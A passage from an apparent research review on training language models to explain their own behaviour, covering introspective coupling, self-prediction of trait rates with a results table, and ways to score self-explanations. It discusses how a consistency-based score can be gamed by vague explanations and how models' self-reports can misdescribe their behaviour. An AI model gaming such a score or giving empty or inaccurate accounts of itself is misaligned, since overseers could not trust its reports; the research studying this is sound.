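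That large advantage conflicts with the result from Karvonen and colleagues, who used the same two models and found none. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that their data, being more varied, would have to be much larger to produce one. A difference between the tasks could also explain the conflict. Once the hint is removed, Qwen can answer the remaining question itself, and its answer is the correct prediction. It can't as easily work out how often an edit would change a long reply about code.

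Li and colleagues also found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on tasks they can't solve by just answering a question. In one, they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity and asked both Qwen and Llama what Qwen would then output. Qwen predicted the exact output 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. Models may therefore use some information about their own workings, though this doesn't show that they could use it to explain an ordinary decision.

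### Explaining a model that training has changed

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so the explanations in the training data may no longer be true of it. *Strangers to Themselves* and *Introspective Coupling* both examine this problem and report less discouraging results than one might expect.

*Introspective Coupling* used the hint task from Li and colleagues and tasks about moral judgments and refusals. It kept the explanations in the training data fixed and added a penalty for changes in the model's ordinary answers. The answers still drifted somewhat, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. The researchers call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations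 fitted the old behaviour better.

They then tested how accurate the training explanations need to be. At every training step, they made a chosen share of the training explanations true of the model at that moment and the rest false at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true, and the model's explanations became poor when 60% or fewer were.

The threshold of about 0.7 shouldn't be taken as a general rule. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of its own only 53% of the time. Its explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may be more harmful than another model's consistent habits. The researchers also report some evidence, from changing the learning rate, that agreement isn't the only factor.

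Coupling also extended to new behaviour. While a model learned to explain its use of hints, it also learned answers to nonsense questions, but its training included no explanations of those answers. It could then explain 90.5% of them correctly.

The models may have learned a procedure instead of a set of facts about themselves. If a model predicts what it would answer without the hint by working out that answer, its prediction will change whenever the answer does. Consistent with this, changes to internal activity that shifted a model's answers also shifted its explanations (the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty).

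A model can't work out its rate of behaviour across many situations so easily. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on such rates. The models saw example questions about their traits and predicted how often they would answer yes in 100 similar cases. From these predictions, the researchers calculated how much more often a model would claim a trait when "yes" meant having it than when "no" meant having it. They then measured each model again, because training had changed its behaviour. The first three columns of figures are correlations.

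| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | –0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes how it behaved before training. Their figures fit that account better for Qwen, whose predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, but its predictions changed with it, much as in introspective coupling. Blandfort and Pawar's advice to measure a model again after training is sound, because nobody could have known beforehand which models' predictions would change with their behaviour.

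The gains were narrow. Llama's self-reports about bias in its decisions improved by 0.22, but the average behaviour of other models also predicted Llama's behaviour better, by 0.13. Over half of the gain may therefore have come from Llama becoming more like other models, which makes a generic self-description more accurate without any new self-knowledge. In another experiment, training Llama to predict features of individual replies raised its accuracy from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

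### Scoring empty and wrong claims

This evidence suggests that training can make explanations specific much faster than it makes them accurate. Qwen3-8B went from almost never citing the user's opinion as a reason for its answer to nearly always citing it, but its explanations were correct no more often. The other studies show that accuracy can improve too, but they used tasks where wrong answers counted against the model and empty answers were either impossible or received no credit.

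A training score that penalises incorrect self-explanations can easily miss vague ones. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves are consistent with their behaviour. In their simplest version, a consistent pair of description and behaviour scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores –1. "I weigh all the relevant factors" would almost always get the best possible score, because almost no behaviour is inconsistent with it. Pres and colleagues also recommend keeping an ordinary training objective to prevent trivial solutions. That might keep the model's other answers useful, but it wouldn't by itself make the description more specific.

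The opposite mistake is to reward explanations for naming causes without checking cases where those causes made no difference. Scoring each explanation by how much it improves the accuracy of a simulator's predictions avoids both mistakes. An explanation scores zero if it leaves accuracy unchanged and loses points if it misleads the simulator. A model that can't identify why it gave an answer then scores best by saying so.

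The choice of simulator still matters, because if Karvonen and colleagues had trained the models with their weakest simulators, they would have rewarded explanations that made the strongest simulators less accurate. Training with a strong simulator is safer, though even a good explanation will often receive little reward.
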